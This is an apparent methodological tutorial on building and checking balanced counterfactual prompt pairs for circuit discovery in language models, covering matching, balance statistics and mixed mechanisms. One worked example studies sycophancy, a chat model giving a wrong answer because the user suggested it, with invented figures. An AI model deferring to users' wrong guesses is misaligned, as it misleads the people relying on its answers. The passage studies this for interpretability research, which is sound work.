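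Choosing donors by logit difference also breaks the rule that matching should ignore outcomes. Guo and colleagues did this to keep the swapped activations realistic, but it left matched pairs less balanced on relation than random pairs.

### Prompts of varying length

Without a fixed template, the seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so it makes little sense to average an edge's score at position 7 over both. Many methods sum the scores over all positions instead, but positive and negative scores can then cancel. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of cancellation on IOI by ranking the edges with and without it. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent when they changed only the sample of prompts.

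Their solution is a *dataset schema*, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. In the greater-than task, "war" and "Black Plague" would both belong to the span "subject", although one is longer. An edge between two spans gets the score

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that run between those spans, and $g_x(e')$ is the ordinary patching estimate for one of them. The inner sum covers all the tokens in the two spans, and the outer one averages over prompts. On the greater-than task, circuits that distinguished positions were about as faithful as ordinary circuits with far more edges.

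The fixed order limits which prompts can share a schema. ABBA and BABA prompts put the two names in opposite orders, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat them as two datasets. Putting both names in one span would have avoided this, but it would have mixed the signals from the two people. A schema aligns positions only across pairs, so the two prompts within a pair still need the same number of tokens.

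Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schemas. It drafted one for each of three groups of five prompts and then merged the drafts. They accepted the merged schema if the language model could apply it to at least 80 per cent of the 15 prompts. On its own, the language model put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When they also marked the tokens that most affected the studied model's output, the language model separated the last two digits, as the human schema did. The marks made the circuits more faithful, but they bring information about the outcome into the design, so it would be safer to compute them on prompts that the main analysis does not use.

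### Validating generated pairs

CircuitKIT can write counterfactuals automatically. An *entity swap* replaces a name or place with another of the same type, a *token swap* replaces a word with another single-token word of the same part of speech, and a *role swap* exchanges the subject and object of a sentence. The role swap is the best matched because it can use the same words in a different order. An entity swap controls the type of the name and usually its length, but not its frequency, so it could replace a famous city with an obscure one. The library also includes edits that leave the answer unchanged, for testing a finished circuit.

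Before discovery starts, the library grades a dataset green, yellow or red. It checks that token counts match, each answer is a single token, no pairs are duplicated, answers are evenly distributed, the model is right often enough, and the logit difference is large enough to measure. Optional checks test whether the edit changed the label as intended and how much it changed the text's meaning, as measured by an embedding. These checks can catch pairs that would break the method or produce noise, but a dataset in which every clean prompt is about geography and every counterfactual is about medicine could still pass most of them.

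Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, validated more complicated prompts, each containing several solved logic problems followed by a new problem with facts such as "Q is true" and rules such as "If Q then P". Single capital letters stand for the statements, which makes it easy to keep prompt length constant. Nguyen and colleagues made four types of edit, each meant to change one decision in the reasoning. Replacing a fact changes which premise the model should pick, and changing a rule's condition changes which rule it should apply. Rewriting two rules so that the next step needs two premises instead of one changes whether the model should stop after the first premise. Solving the example problems in a different search order changes which strategy it should follow.

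A program generates a prompt, edits it and keeps the pair only if both versions have the same structure. It stops when it has enough pairs or has made ten times as many attempts as the number of pairs requested. A dataset could therefore include only the one in ten prompts whose structure the edit preserved, so the acceptance rate is worth reporting.

Identical structure does not guarantee that a pair of prompts differs in only one decision. In an example of the rule edit, Nguyen and colleagues change "If O then U" to "If P then U". This changes the rule in the correct next step from Rule 2 to Rule 5, but it also changes the premise from O to M. The premise comes before the rule in the model's answer, so the two prompts already differ in the premise when the model has to choose the rule. A head that responds to the premise could score highly as a "rule selection" head. A stricter validator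 would list every position where the two prompts differ and reject the pair if any lay outside the slots the researcher meant to change.

### Matching prompts from natural text

If a behaviour does not fit a template, the researcher has to find a partner for each prompt in a collection of existing text. The resulting pairs suit methods that compare groups of prompts or patch only at the last token, but they work poorly for position-by-position patching because words at the same position in two unrelated sentences don't correspond.

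*Nearest-neighbour matching* gives each clean prompt the contrast prompt that is most similar to it. Similarity is often the Mahalanobis distance

$$D_{ij} = (x_i - x_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_i - x_j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ list the nuisance variables of the two prompts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those variables. The matrix puts the variables on a common scale and avoids counting correlated ones twice. Stuart reports that this distance works well with fewer than about eight variables. A caliper rules out partners that are too far away. Researchers can also require exact agreement on the most important variables, such as token count and topic, and use the distance for the rest.

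A simple algorithm matches the clean prompts one at a time, so an early prompt can use up the only good partner for a later one. *Optimal matching* avoids this by minimising the total distance over all pairs. It picks about the same contrast prompts as the simple algorithm but pairs them better, which Stuart considers worthwhile if the pairs themselves matter. The pairs matter in patching because each replacement value comes from one particular partner.

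*Coarsened exact matching* divides each variable into bins, such as 10 to 14 tokens and 15 to 19 tokens, matches prompts that fall into the same bin on every variable, and drops the rest. The bins are easy to report and show how much matched prompts can differ on each variable.

The propensity score reduces all the nuisance variables to one number, the probability that a prompt is clean. Stuart mentions a common caliper of a quarter of a standard deviation of the score's log-odds. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object that two units with the same score can have quite different values of these variables. Suppose clean prompts tend to be longer and to contain rarer words. A long prompt with common words can then have the same score as a short prompt with rare words, and the algorithm may pair them. Such mismatches can even out over a large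 sample, but every patch in such a pair mixes the target variable with length and word frequency. King and Nielsen also show that if the groups are already well balanced, matching on the score amounts to discarding units at random, which makes the balance worse. They accept other uses of the score, so a researcher could use it to exclude prompts with no counterpart in the other set, and then match the remaining prompts on the variables themselves.

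#### Embeddings that contain the target

Researchers may prefer to match on a text embedding, which captures topic and style without requiring them to list variables. But the embedding also captures the words that define the target, so the two groups can end up with no similar members. Neubrander and colleagues simulated documents and summarised each one by its mix of topics. With the defining words included, 99.98 per cent of the documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting those words before computing the topics reduced the share to 1.7 per cent.

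They found a similar pattern with a language model trained on Amazon reviews. An existing method that left the words visible gave 2 to 6 per cent of the reviews scores between 0.1 and 0.9, while their masking method gave 87 to 98 per cent scores in that range. Some of the improvement came from a training penalty on extreme scores, which the existing method lacked. Neubrander and colleagues also warn that a placeholder can reveal the target. If only toxic comments contain words to hide, a comment with a placeholder must be toxic. Deleting the words leaves no placeholder but removes information about word order and length.

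#### Pairing on many variables

Better algorithms cannot fully solve the problem of a long list of variables. Cytrynbaum (2026), in *The Limits of Experimental Design*, studied randomised experiments that pair similar people and treat one member of each pair. The measure was *excess variance*, the amount by which the variance of the estimate exceeds a standard efficiency bound. With $n$ people and $d$ variables, no pairing rule can guarantee an excess variance below

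$$\frac{1}{2\pi e}\, n^{-2/d}$$

even if the outcome depends on the variables in a simple linear way. With two variables, doubling the sample halves this limit. With 20 variables, halving it takes 1,024 times as many people, because good partners become so rare.

The theorem is about randomised experiments, and prompts collected from natural text are not randomised. However, Cytrynbaum notes that the same scarcity of close partners leaves bias in matched observational studies, and proposes balancing simpler features of the groups instead of seeking partners that match on every variable. In simulations based on 12 published experiments, these designs always gave less variable estimates than matched pairs. For prompts, a reasonable adaptation is to match closely on the two or three variables most likely to affect the logit difference and to balance only the group averages of the others. Minimal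 edits avoid the limit on matching altogether, because the unchanged text keeps any number of variables the same.

### Fixing the design

Researchers can rematch as often as they like before they look at outcomes. Stuart compares this to rejecting a random assignment that happened to put most of the older patients in one group. When matching prompts, researchers can freely inspect token counts, word frequencies and topics. Patching scores, the resulting circuits and the logit differences on the prompts being compared are all outcomes.

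It is hard to avoid looking at some of the model's results while constructing the pairs, since there is no point in patching a task the model cannot do. CircuitKIT's checks of accuracy and logit difference are examples. One compromise is to run these checks on a pilot set, use the results to settle the templates and filters, and then generate new prompts for the study. The researcher would save the final prompts together with the metric, the discovery method and the rule for selecting edges. If the circuit then looks wrong and the pairs have to change, the paper can report both versions, because adjusting the pairs until the expected heads appear will produce a convincing circuit whether or not it is right.

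### A worked example: agreeing with a wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that makes a chat model sycophantic, so that it gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it. A typical prompt is "A friend and I wondered what the capital of Italy is. My guess is Milan." The model's reply begins "The capital of Italy is", and the metric is the logit of "Milan" minus the logit of "Rome". A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one.

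Deleting the sentence "My guess is Milan." to create the counterfactual makes the prompt about five tokens shorter, so EAP-IG could not compare the two versions without padding. It also removes a mention of Milan, the expression of a guess, and the attribution of that guess to the user, so a head that only copies city names from the prompt would get a high score.

The matched design varies two words in an otherwise fixed sentence. The guess is either "Milan" or "Rome", and it belongs either to the user ("My guess") or to the friend ("His guess"). If each varied word is one token, all four prompts have the same length. Starting with "My brother and I" would have repeated "My" in the user's version only. The values in this table are invented.

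| | "Milan" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| My guess is … | 1.0 | −6.0 |
| His guess is … | −1.5 | −5.5 |

Suppose the metric is −4.0 when nobody guesses. The possible contrasts then give different answers.

| Contrast | Effect | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| User guesses Milan, or nobody guesses | 5.0 | The whole sentence, including its length |
| User guesses Milan or Rome | 7.0 | The stated answer, including any copying of the word |
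| User or friend guesses Milan | 2.5 | The speaker, when the guess is wrong |
| Effect of the stated answer for the user, minus the same effect for the friend | 3.0 | The extra influence of the user's guess |

The stated answer has an effect of 7.0 when the user guesses and 4.0 when the friend does. Most of the model's apparent deference to the user would therefore occur no matter who guessed, through copying or trust in any stated opinion. The remaining 3.0 is specific to the user, but may be an underestimate because the model could take the user's report of the friend's guess as a sign that the user agrees.

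The researcher can calculate the same difference for each edge, using the patching score $S_e$ from earlier, with the clean prompt first and the counterfactual second:

$$I_e^{\text{speaker}} = S_e(\text{My Milan}, \text{His Milan}) - S_e(\text{My Rome}, \text{His Rome})$$

$$I_e^{\text{answer}} = S_e(\text{My Milan}, \text{My Rome}) - S_e(\text{His Milan}, \text{His Rome})$$

Both subtractions give 3.0 for whole prompts, but they can differ for a single edge. An edge that carries only the speaker's identity has an answer score of zero, because its value is the same whichever city the prompt mentions. Likewise, an edge that carries only the city has a speaker score of zero. A mechanism that combines speaker and city information needs both kinds of edge, so the researcher should compute both scores. This extension of the factorial logic to edges still needs testing in circuit research.

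In these four prompts "Milan" is always wrong, so an effect of the word itself could be mistaken for an effect of falsehood. A second question, about the capital of Lombardy, the Italian region around Milan, can counterbalance this. "Milan" is then right and "Rome" wrong, and the metric becomes the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Milan". The full dataset would contain many such pairs of questions, with "her" replacing "his" in half of them.

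The version without a user's guess is still useful because it shows whether the model answers correctly before anyone suggests an answer. It provides a baseline, like test scores recorded before a new course begins, and Stuart lists such scores among the variables most worth matching closely. The researcher can therefore keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in this version, and define the population as questions of that kind. Keeping only questions on which the model switches to the user's guess would instead select the sample by its outcome.

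## How can one check that the two sets of prompts are balanced?

After building the pairs, a researcher can measure how similar the two sets of prompts are before computing any patching scores. Stuart calls this perhaps the most important step in matching, and advises researchers to reject a badly unbalanced sample and try another matching method. Ideally they would compare the joint distribution of all the nuisance variables, but most combinations of length, template and word frequency occur in few prompts or none, so researchers use several simpler measures, each of which can miss some imbalances.

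### Comparing one variable at a time

The most common measure is the *standardised mean difference*,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the means of a nuisance variable in the clean and counterfactual prompts, and $s$ is a standard deviation. Stuart takes $s$ from the full treated group, which here means the clean prompts before matching. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, pools the two groups instead. The result has no units, so token counts and word frequencies can share a scale.

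Suppose the clean prompts average 14.0 tokens and the candidate counterfactuals 15.5, with a standard deviation of 3. The absolute standardized difference is 1.5/3 = 0.5. After pairing on length, the means are 14.0 and 14.2, and the difference falls to 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07. Stuart recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching. If pairing had removed the longest and shortest prompts and cut the standard deviation to 1, dividing by the new value would give 0.2 and understate the improvement.

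Two sets can have the same mean and still differ in spread. If both average 14 tokens, but the standard deviation is 3 in the clean set and 6 in the counterfactual set, $d$ is zero, but the *variance ratio* is 9/36, or 0.25, when it should be close to 1. This matters if the effect of length is nonlinear. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.01 times the square of a prompt's distance from 14 tokens. The average fall is then 0.09 in the clean set and 0.36 in the counterfactual set, so length alone makes the two averages differ by 0.27.

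The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* compares the whole distributions of the two sets. For each length, the researcher finds the share of prompts in each set that are no longer than that length. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares. If the lengths in the last example follow bell curves, about 91 per cent of the clean prompts and 75 per cent of the counterfactuals have at most 18 tokens, which gives a distance of 0.16. *Assessing Balance*, a guide to the matching software MatchIt, adds that the average gap can reveal imbalance that the maximum misses. A *quantile plot* shows where the sets differ by plotting each quantile of one set, such as the median, against the same quantile of the other. If the distributions are identical, the points lie on the diagonal.

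Length and frequency are numbers, but template and topic are categories. For these, *Cramér's V* measures how much the mix differs between two sets:

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

$N$ is the total number of prompts. $\chi^2$ is the sum of $(O - E)^2 / E$ over the cells of the table, where $O$ is the observed count and $E$ is the expected count. $V$ is 0 if both sets have the same mix and 1 if they have no category in common. If 60 of 100 clean prompts use template A and 40 use template B, while 40 of 100 counterfactual prompts use A and 60 use B, $\chi^2$ is 8 and $V$ is 0.2.

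Variables that are balanced one by one can still be unbalanced in combination. For example, if the long clean prompts all contain rare names and the short ones common names, while the counterfactuals have the reverse pairing, length and name frequency can each match perfectly even though their combinations differ. Austin simulated a treatment with no effect, in which the product of two variables influenced both who received it and the outcome. Matching that ignored the product left differences of only 0.04 on each variable, but 0.45 on the product, and produced a spurious effect of 0.35. Including the product in the matching reduced the spurious effect to 0.02. Stuart therefore recommends computing $d$ for squares and two-way products as well.

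### How small is small enough?

The usual limits come from the statistician Donald Rubin, who proposed in 2001 that the standardised difference should be below 0.25 and the variance ratio between 0.5 and 2. Stuart explains that these are conditions for trusting *regression adjustment*, which uses a fitted equation to remove the remaining differences between the groups. Rubin's own measures centred on the propensity score, though researchers often apply the limits to each variable. By this standard, the unmatched lengths above fail with a standardised difference of 0.5, and the paired lengths pass with 0.07. The sets with equal means fail because of their variance ratio.

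Many medical researchers prefer a stricter limit of 0.1. For two bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.1 means that 7.7 per cent of their combined area does not overlap. Austin and Li both report that there is no widely accepted limit, and Austin suggests a tighter one for variables that strongly predict the outcome. Researchers still use 0.1. For example, *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, which compares ways of identifying breast cancer patients in medical records, set that limit in advance for all 13 of its variables.

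A simulation in Branson's *Is My Matched Dataset As-If Randomized, More, or Less?* (2018) shows that matched data can meet this limit and still give a badly biased estimate. Matching kept the differences on eight variables below 0.1, but in an example dataset they averaged 0.096. Together, these small differences produced a bias of 0.92 in estimating a true effect of 1. Tightening the limit to 0.01 cut the bias to 0.05. The eight variables explained 90 per cent of the variation in this outcome, so even small differences in them mattered.

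These limits are rules of thumb and have not been calibrated for circuits. The harm an imbalance does depends on its size and on how strongly the variable affects the model. If prompt length has a standard deviation of 3 tokens, $d = 0.1$ is a gap of 0.3 tokens between the two means. That gap shifts an edge's average score by 0.15 if each extra token changes the score by 0.5, but by only 0.003 if each token changes it by 0.01.

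Balance can be checked with a *prognostic score*, which in medicine predicts how each person would fare without the treatment. *Assessing Balance* reports that balance on this score closely tracks bias. A circuit researcher could use a pilot set of counterfactual prompts to fit an equation that predicts the logit difference from length, frequency and format. The gap between the equation's predictions for the two sets of study prompts would then measure their imbalance in logits, so it could be compared directly with the total effect, for example 0.05 against 3.5. The score can still miss nuisance effects that cancel in the output but not in individual edges.

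### Why a non-significant test does not show balance

Many researchers instead run a *t*-test on each nuisance variable and call the groups matched if the difference is not statistically significant. For two groups of $n$ prompts, the test statistic is roughly

$$t = d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

and values above about 2 count as significant. An imbalance of 0.25 gives $t = 2.5$ with 200 prompts a side, but only 1.25 with 50. A researcher could therefore "achieve balance" by deleting three quarters of the prompts at random. Stuart cites a study in which randomly discarding controls had just this effect. The opposite error occurs in large samples. The breast cancer study had more than 555,000 pairs in each comparison, enough for a trivial difference of 0.01 to give a $t$ above 5.

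*A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) found this practice widespread in research on language and the brain, where scientists choose word lists much as circuit researchers choose prompts. The paper examined issues of the journal *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013. Of 86 articles that described measurable properties of their stimuli or participants, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 took a non-significant result to mean the groups were equal.

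These tests also concern the wrong population. A researcher comparing animate with inanimate nouns needs to know whether the chosen animate nouns are more frequent than the chosen inanimate ones, and can calculate this directly. Whether animate nouns are more frequent in the language as a whole is irrelevant. Prompt templates are a partial exception because a generator does define a wider population, but the researcher can then generate 100,000 prompts and measure the imbalance almost exactly.

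*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends an *equivalence test* to show that a difference is negligible, with the largest acceptable difference fixed before seeing the data. In the simplest version, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie within that margin on either side of zero. With 200 prompts a side and an observed $d$ of 0.05, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, which establishes equivalence within 0.25 but not within 0.1. Small samples make this test harder to pass, whereas they make it easier to pass an ordinary test, where passing means finding no significant difference.

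### Randomisation tests

Some statisticians still defend balance tests that use a randomised experiment as the standard of comparison. Hansen and Bowers (2008), in *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies*, base their tests on random reassignment of the treatment, and *New multivariate tests for assessing covariate balance in matched observational studies* (2016) uses the same benchmark. Branson's version, adapted to prompt pairs, works as follows.

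1. Choose a measure of imbalance, such as the absolute value of $d$ for length.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which prompt counts as clean, and recompute the measure.
3. Repeat step 2 about 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of these shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one.

A small share means that chance would rarely produce so much imbalance, so the way the researcher built or selected the pairs probably favours one side. Austin used this kind of shuffling on matched heart patients. In that study, 95 per cent of the shuffled differences in haemoglobin lay between −0.234 and 0.234 with 100 pairs, and between −0.166 and 0.166 with 200 pairs. In datasets of this size, differences would often exceed the 0.1 limit by chance alone.

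The test therefore helps distinguish systematic from accidental imbalance. An accidental imbalance still affects the average score in this dataset, but would tend to disappear over fresh draws of prompts. Branson warns that a test may find nothing because it had too little data, and says some researchers guard against this by treating shares of up to 0.15 or 0.2 as a warning. The objection about the wrong population doesn't apply to shuffling, which uses only the prompts at hand. Shuffling does not show that an imbalance is too small to matter, so the size of $d$ still belongs in the report.

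### A balance table from a study of GPT-2

Guo and colleagues, who swapped activations between factual prompts, included a balance table for their main experiment on GPT-2 small. They matched 500 pairs of prompts on the model's outputs and internal contributions, then checked three properties of the prompts that they had not matched on. For comparison, they also paired prompts at random.

| Variable | Measure | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
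|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Standardised mean difference | 0.041 | −0.033 |
| Relation type, such as ownership or location | Cramér's V | 0.229 | 0.173 |
| Rough category of the answer | Cramér's V | 0.091 | 0.040 |

They treated values below 0.10 as balanced, so length passes easily, answer category passes narrowly and relation type fails. But relation type also fails under random pairing, which suggests that 0.10 is the wrong limit for it. Even when two sets come from the same population, $\chi^2$ averages one less than the number of categories, so with 1,000 prompts and about 30 relation types, chance alone would give a $V$ of about 0.17. The matched value of 0.229 is still higher, and Guo and colleagues report a probability of 0.018 that chance would produce an imbalance this large.

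They then checked whether the imbalance could explain their main result, that swapping the first MLP's output had a larger effect than swapping any other layer's. They weighted each pair by how often its two relations would occur together if drawn independently, divided by how often they actually did, so that pairs with over-represented combinations counted less. The first MLP's score rose slightly, from 0.181 to 0.197, and was still the highest of the 24 attention and MLP layers by a wide margin.

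The check was worth making because the MLP's score depended heavily on the relation. Of the 22 relations with at least ten prompts, half had scores of 0.10 or lower, and one reached 0.93. A different mix of relations could easily have changed the average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting cannot add combinations of relations that never occurred in the pairs.

### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

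A classifier can check many variables and their combinations at once. The researcher describes each prompt using only its nuisance features, such as token count, template, punctuation and the frequency of the changed word, and trains a simple classifier to predict which set the prompt came from. If the sets are balanced, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, turned this idea into a formal test. They record the classifier's accuracy, then repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and record its new accuracy. A flexible classifier can reach high accuracy by memorising noise, but it can memorise shuffled labels just as well, so the comparison stays fair. By contrast, in data on 1,003 criminal defendants, a standard test from a regression with 206 coefficients flagged an imbalance about 35 per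 cent of the time when the assignment was random, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

They also simulated two groups whose three variables had identical distributions but different correlations. A table of means cannot show this difference, and a logistic regression without product terms could not detect it. Adding the product terms made it detectable, as did using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). The same test found imbalance in a published study of bombed villages in Chechnya, although the villages had seemed well matched on nearly every variable considered separately.

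For a single normally distributed variable, the best possible accuracy is about 60 per cent when $d$ is 0.5, 55 per cent when it is 0.25 and 52 per cent when it is 0.1. Accuracy well above what the separate differences predict suggests that the imbalance lies in a combination of variables.

When the method is applied to prompt pairs, the features must leave out the words that carry the target variable, as in matching on embeddings. If the researcher measures accuracy on held-out prompts, both members of a pair should be held out together. Otherwise a test prompt's closest neighbour in the training data may be its own partner, which has the opposite label. Accuracy can then fall below 50 per cent and hide a real imbalance. The researcher should also shuffle labels within pairs, as Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov do for experiments with blocks of similar units.

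If a classifier can distinguish the two sets of prompts, the sets differ, but this doesn't show that the language model uses the difference. The researcher can see what to fix from the features the classifier relies on. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) also uses a classifier to calculate weights that balance the groups, and proves that the remaining bias is limited by how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. A classifier's failure to distinguish the sets is weaker evidence that they are balanced, because the classifier may be too simple and cannot detect differences in features that nobody measured.

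### Agreement within each pair

All the measures so far compare one set with the other, but patching also depends on the individual pairs. Suppose both sets have the same distribution of prompt lengths, but the clean prompt is five tokens longer than its counterfactual in half of the pairs and five tokens shorter in the other half. Every group measure of length would show perfect balance, even though EAP-IG could not run on any pair because the two prompts differ in length.

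Averaging over pairs, like counterbalancing, cancels errors that are equal and opposite. It does not cancel them in measures that square the change, such as the swap effect of Guo and colleagues.

A small but constant mismatch can also be easy to miss. If every clean prompt is one token longer than its partner and lengths have a standard deviation of 10, the standardized mean difference $d$ is only 0.1. A classifier given the length of a single prompt would do barely better than guessing, but one given both lengths in a pair could identify the clean prompt every time.

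Stuart notes that propensity score matching can pair quite different units, so analysts commonly pool the matched units and compare the groups as a whole. For patching, a researcher should also report the share of pairs that agree exactly on each important variable, and the typical and largest differences among the rest. If every pair agrees exactly on a variable, the two sets are balanced on it. When the prompts in each pair differ only by a minimal edit, the researcher needs to check only the properties of the edited words.

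### A table for a circuit paper

Circuit papers could model their balance tables on those in medical papers. *Measuring the burden of nosocomial infection in cancer patients* lists the mean of each variable in both groups, the standardised difference, the variance ratio, and the average and largest gaps between the distributions, all before and after matching. A circuit paper could use fewer columns and add agreement within pairs. The table below describes an invented dataset of 200 pairs from natural text, with standard deviations in brackets. "Difference" is Cramér's V for the source of the text and the absolute standardised difference for the other variables.

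| Nuisance variable | Clean | Counterfactual | Difference before matching | Difference after | Variance ratio after | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 14.0 (3.0) | 14.2 (3.1) | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Log frequency of key word | 4.1 (0.6) | 3.9 (0.7) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 62%, within 0.3 |
| Ends in a question mark | 48% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.02 | – | 97% |
| Source of text (four types) | – | – | 0.31 | 0.04 | – | 96% |

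Below the table, the paper could give the classifier's accuracy and the range of accuracies it reached with shuffled labels, for example 57 per cent against a range of 45 to 55. Stuart advises calculating balance in the same way as the final analysis. The table should therefore describe the prompts left after all filtering, count each counterfactual as often as the study uses it, and apply any weights the analysis uses. If the paper reports separate circuits for different templates, it should check balance separately for each template.

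In this example, word frequency remains unbalanced. Writing or finding better pairs is the safest remedy. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend including nuisance variables in the final statistical model as well, and for one edge this could mean fitting

$$S_i = a + b\,\Delta_i + \text{error}$$

where $S_i$ is the edge's score on pair $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the difference in log frequency between its two prompts. The intercept $a$ estimates the average score for pairs with no frequency difference. If the raw average is 0.60, the average $\Delta_i$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.50. This works best if $\Delta_i$ is positive in some pairs and negative in others. If the clean prompt always has the commoner word, no pair lies near zero difference, and the adjusted score depends on the straight line holding where there are no data.

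## What if prompts for the same task use different mechanisms?

Even perfectly matched pairs can give a misleading circuit if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Suppose that in a dataset of 200 pairs, edge A scores 0.8 and edge B scores 0 on 100 pairs, and the scores are reversed on the other 100. Edge C scores 0.4 on every pair. All three edges average 0.4, so a researcher who sees only the averages would put them in one circuit, even though A and B never both contribute on the same pair.

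Statisticians call this *effect heterogeneity*, and matching within pairs doesn't remove it. The usual remedy is a *stratified analysis*, which divides the sample by a variable that may change the effect, such as prompt length, and estimates the effect separately in each group.

### One circuit from two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed tasks to see what circuit discovery would return. One task was addition ("10 + 50 ="). Another was *entity binding*, in which a prompt states which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C. The model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find one circuit for each task and one for a half-and-half mixture, using 600 prompts for each circuit. Every circuit kept the top 5 per cent of edges. They then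 measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The addition circuit and the binding circuit each failed on the other's task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it combined two mechanisms.

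With EAP-IG, the pattern held in all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tried. The most extreme case was GPT-2 small on a mixture of IOI and *sequence completion*, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Exact patching of every edge gave a similar result for this mixture.

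A circuit found on mixed prompts does not always combine the mechanisms for both tasks. With plain EAP, the circuit from the addition and binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding. The size limit probably matters as well. Llama has roughly a million edges, so 5 per cent of them leaves ample room for two mechanisms, but a tighter limit might leave room for only one. The proportions of the mixture also affect the result, since a mechanism that only a few prompts use contributes little to the average score. In the GPT-2 mixture, the circuit reached 88 per cent of the dedicated IOI circuit's score once IOI made up 30 per cent of the prompts.

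### Variants of a single task

Prompts for one task can differ in ways that are easier to miss than a mix of addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants changed the complexity, syntax or vocabulary of the prompts but kept the rule for the right answer. For IOI, they added a third person, used the passive voice or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding, they listed between two and eight items, and asked about each position in the eight-item lists.

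They then tested the circuit from each variant on the others, comparing only variants that differed in one respect. If $C_i$ is the circuit from variant $i$ and $f(C_i, D_j)$ is its faithfulness on prompts of variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The transfer fails if this shortfall exceeds a noise floor estimated by resampling the test prompts. The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models.

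| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit's score depended heavily on the position of the item being asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The circuit for the eighth item scored 0.93 on the questions about that item.

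The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three involve the last position in entity binding, three compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model, and the seventh compares two of the more complicated IOI variants. Some of these failures are narrow. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item fell short on the fourth by 5.9 percentage points, just above the noise floor of 5.3. The name and letter prompts also differ in more than vocabulary. The letter prompts end in "Person" instead of "to", so the model predicts from a different token.

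One-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap, but the search may also have found a poor circuit for one of the variants. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts and slightly higher, 0.47, on four-item lists. The 0.47 counts as a failed transfer because the four-item circuit scored 0.73 on the same lists. The four-item circuit also scored 0.90 on three-item lists. A single mechanism could produce all four scores if the search captured it better using four-item lists than three-item lists. The noise floor doesn't account for this possibility because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed.

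The criterion also counts overshooting as success. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning that its preference for the right answer, measured from the counterfactual baseline, was almost twice as strong as the full model's. The circuit therefore reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

### Different edges with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In four sets of prompts, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. The bands range from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens of training text and are matched on word length. A fifth set samples from all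 four bands in proportion to frequency. The counterfactual replaces the five repeated words with others from the same band, so frequency is balanced within pairs and can act only as a moderator.

They used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models (an open family with public training data) of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five sets of prompts and three independent draws of each set, which produced 75 circuits.

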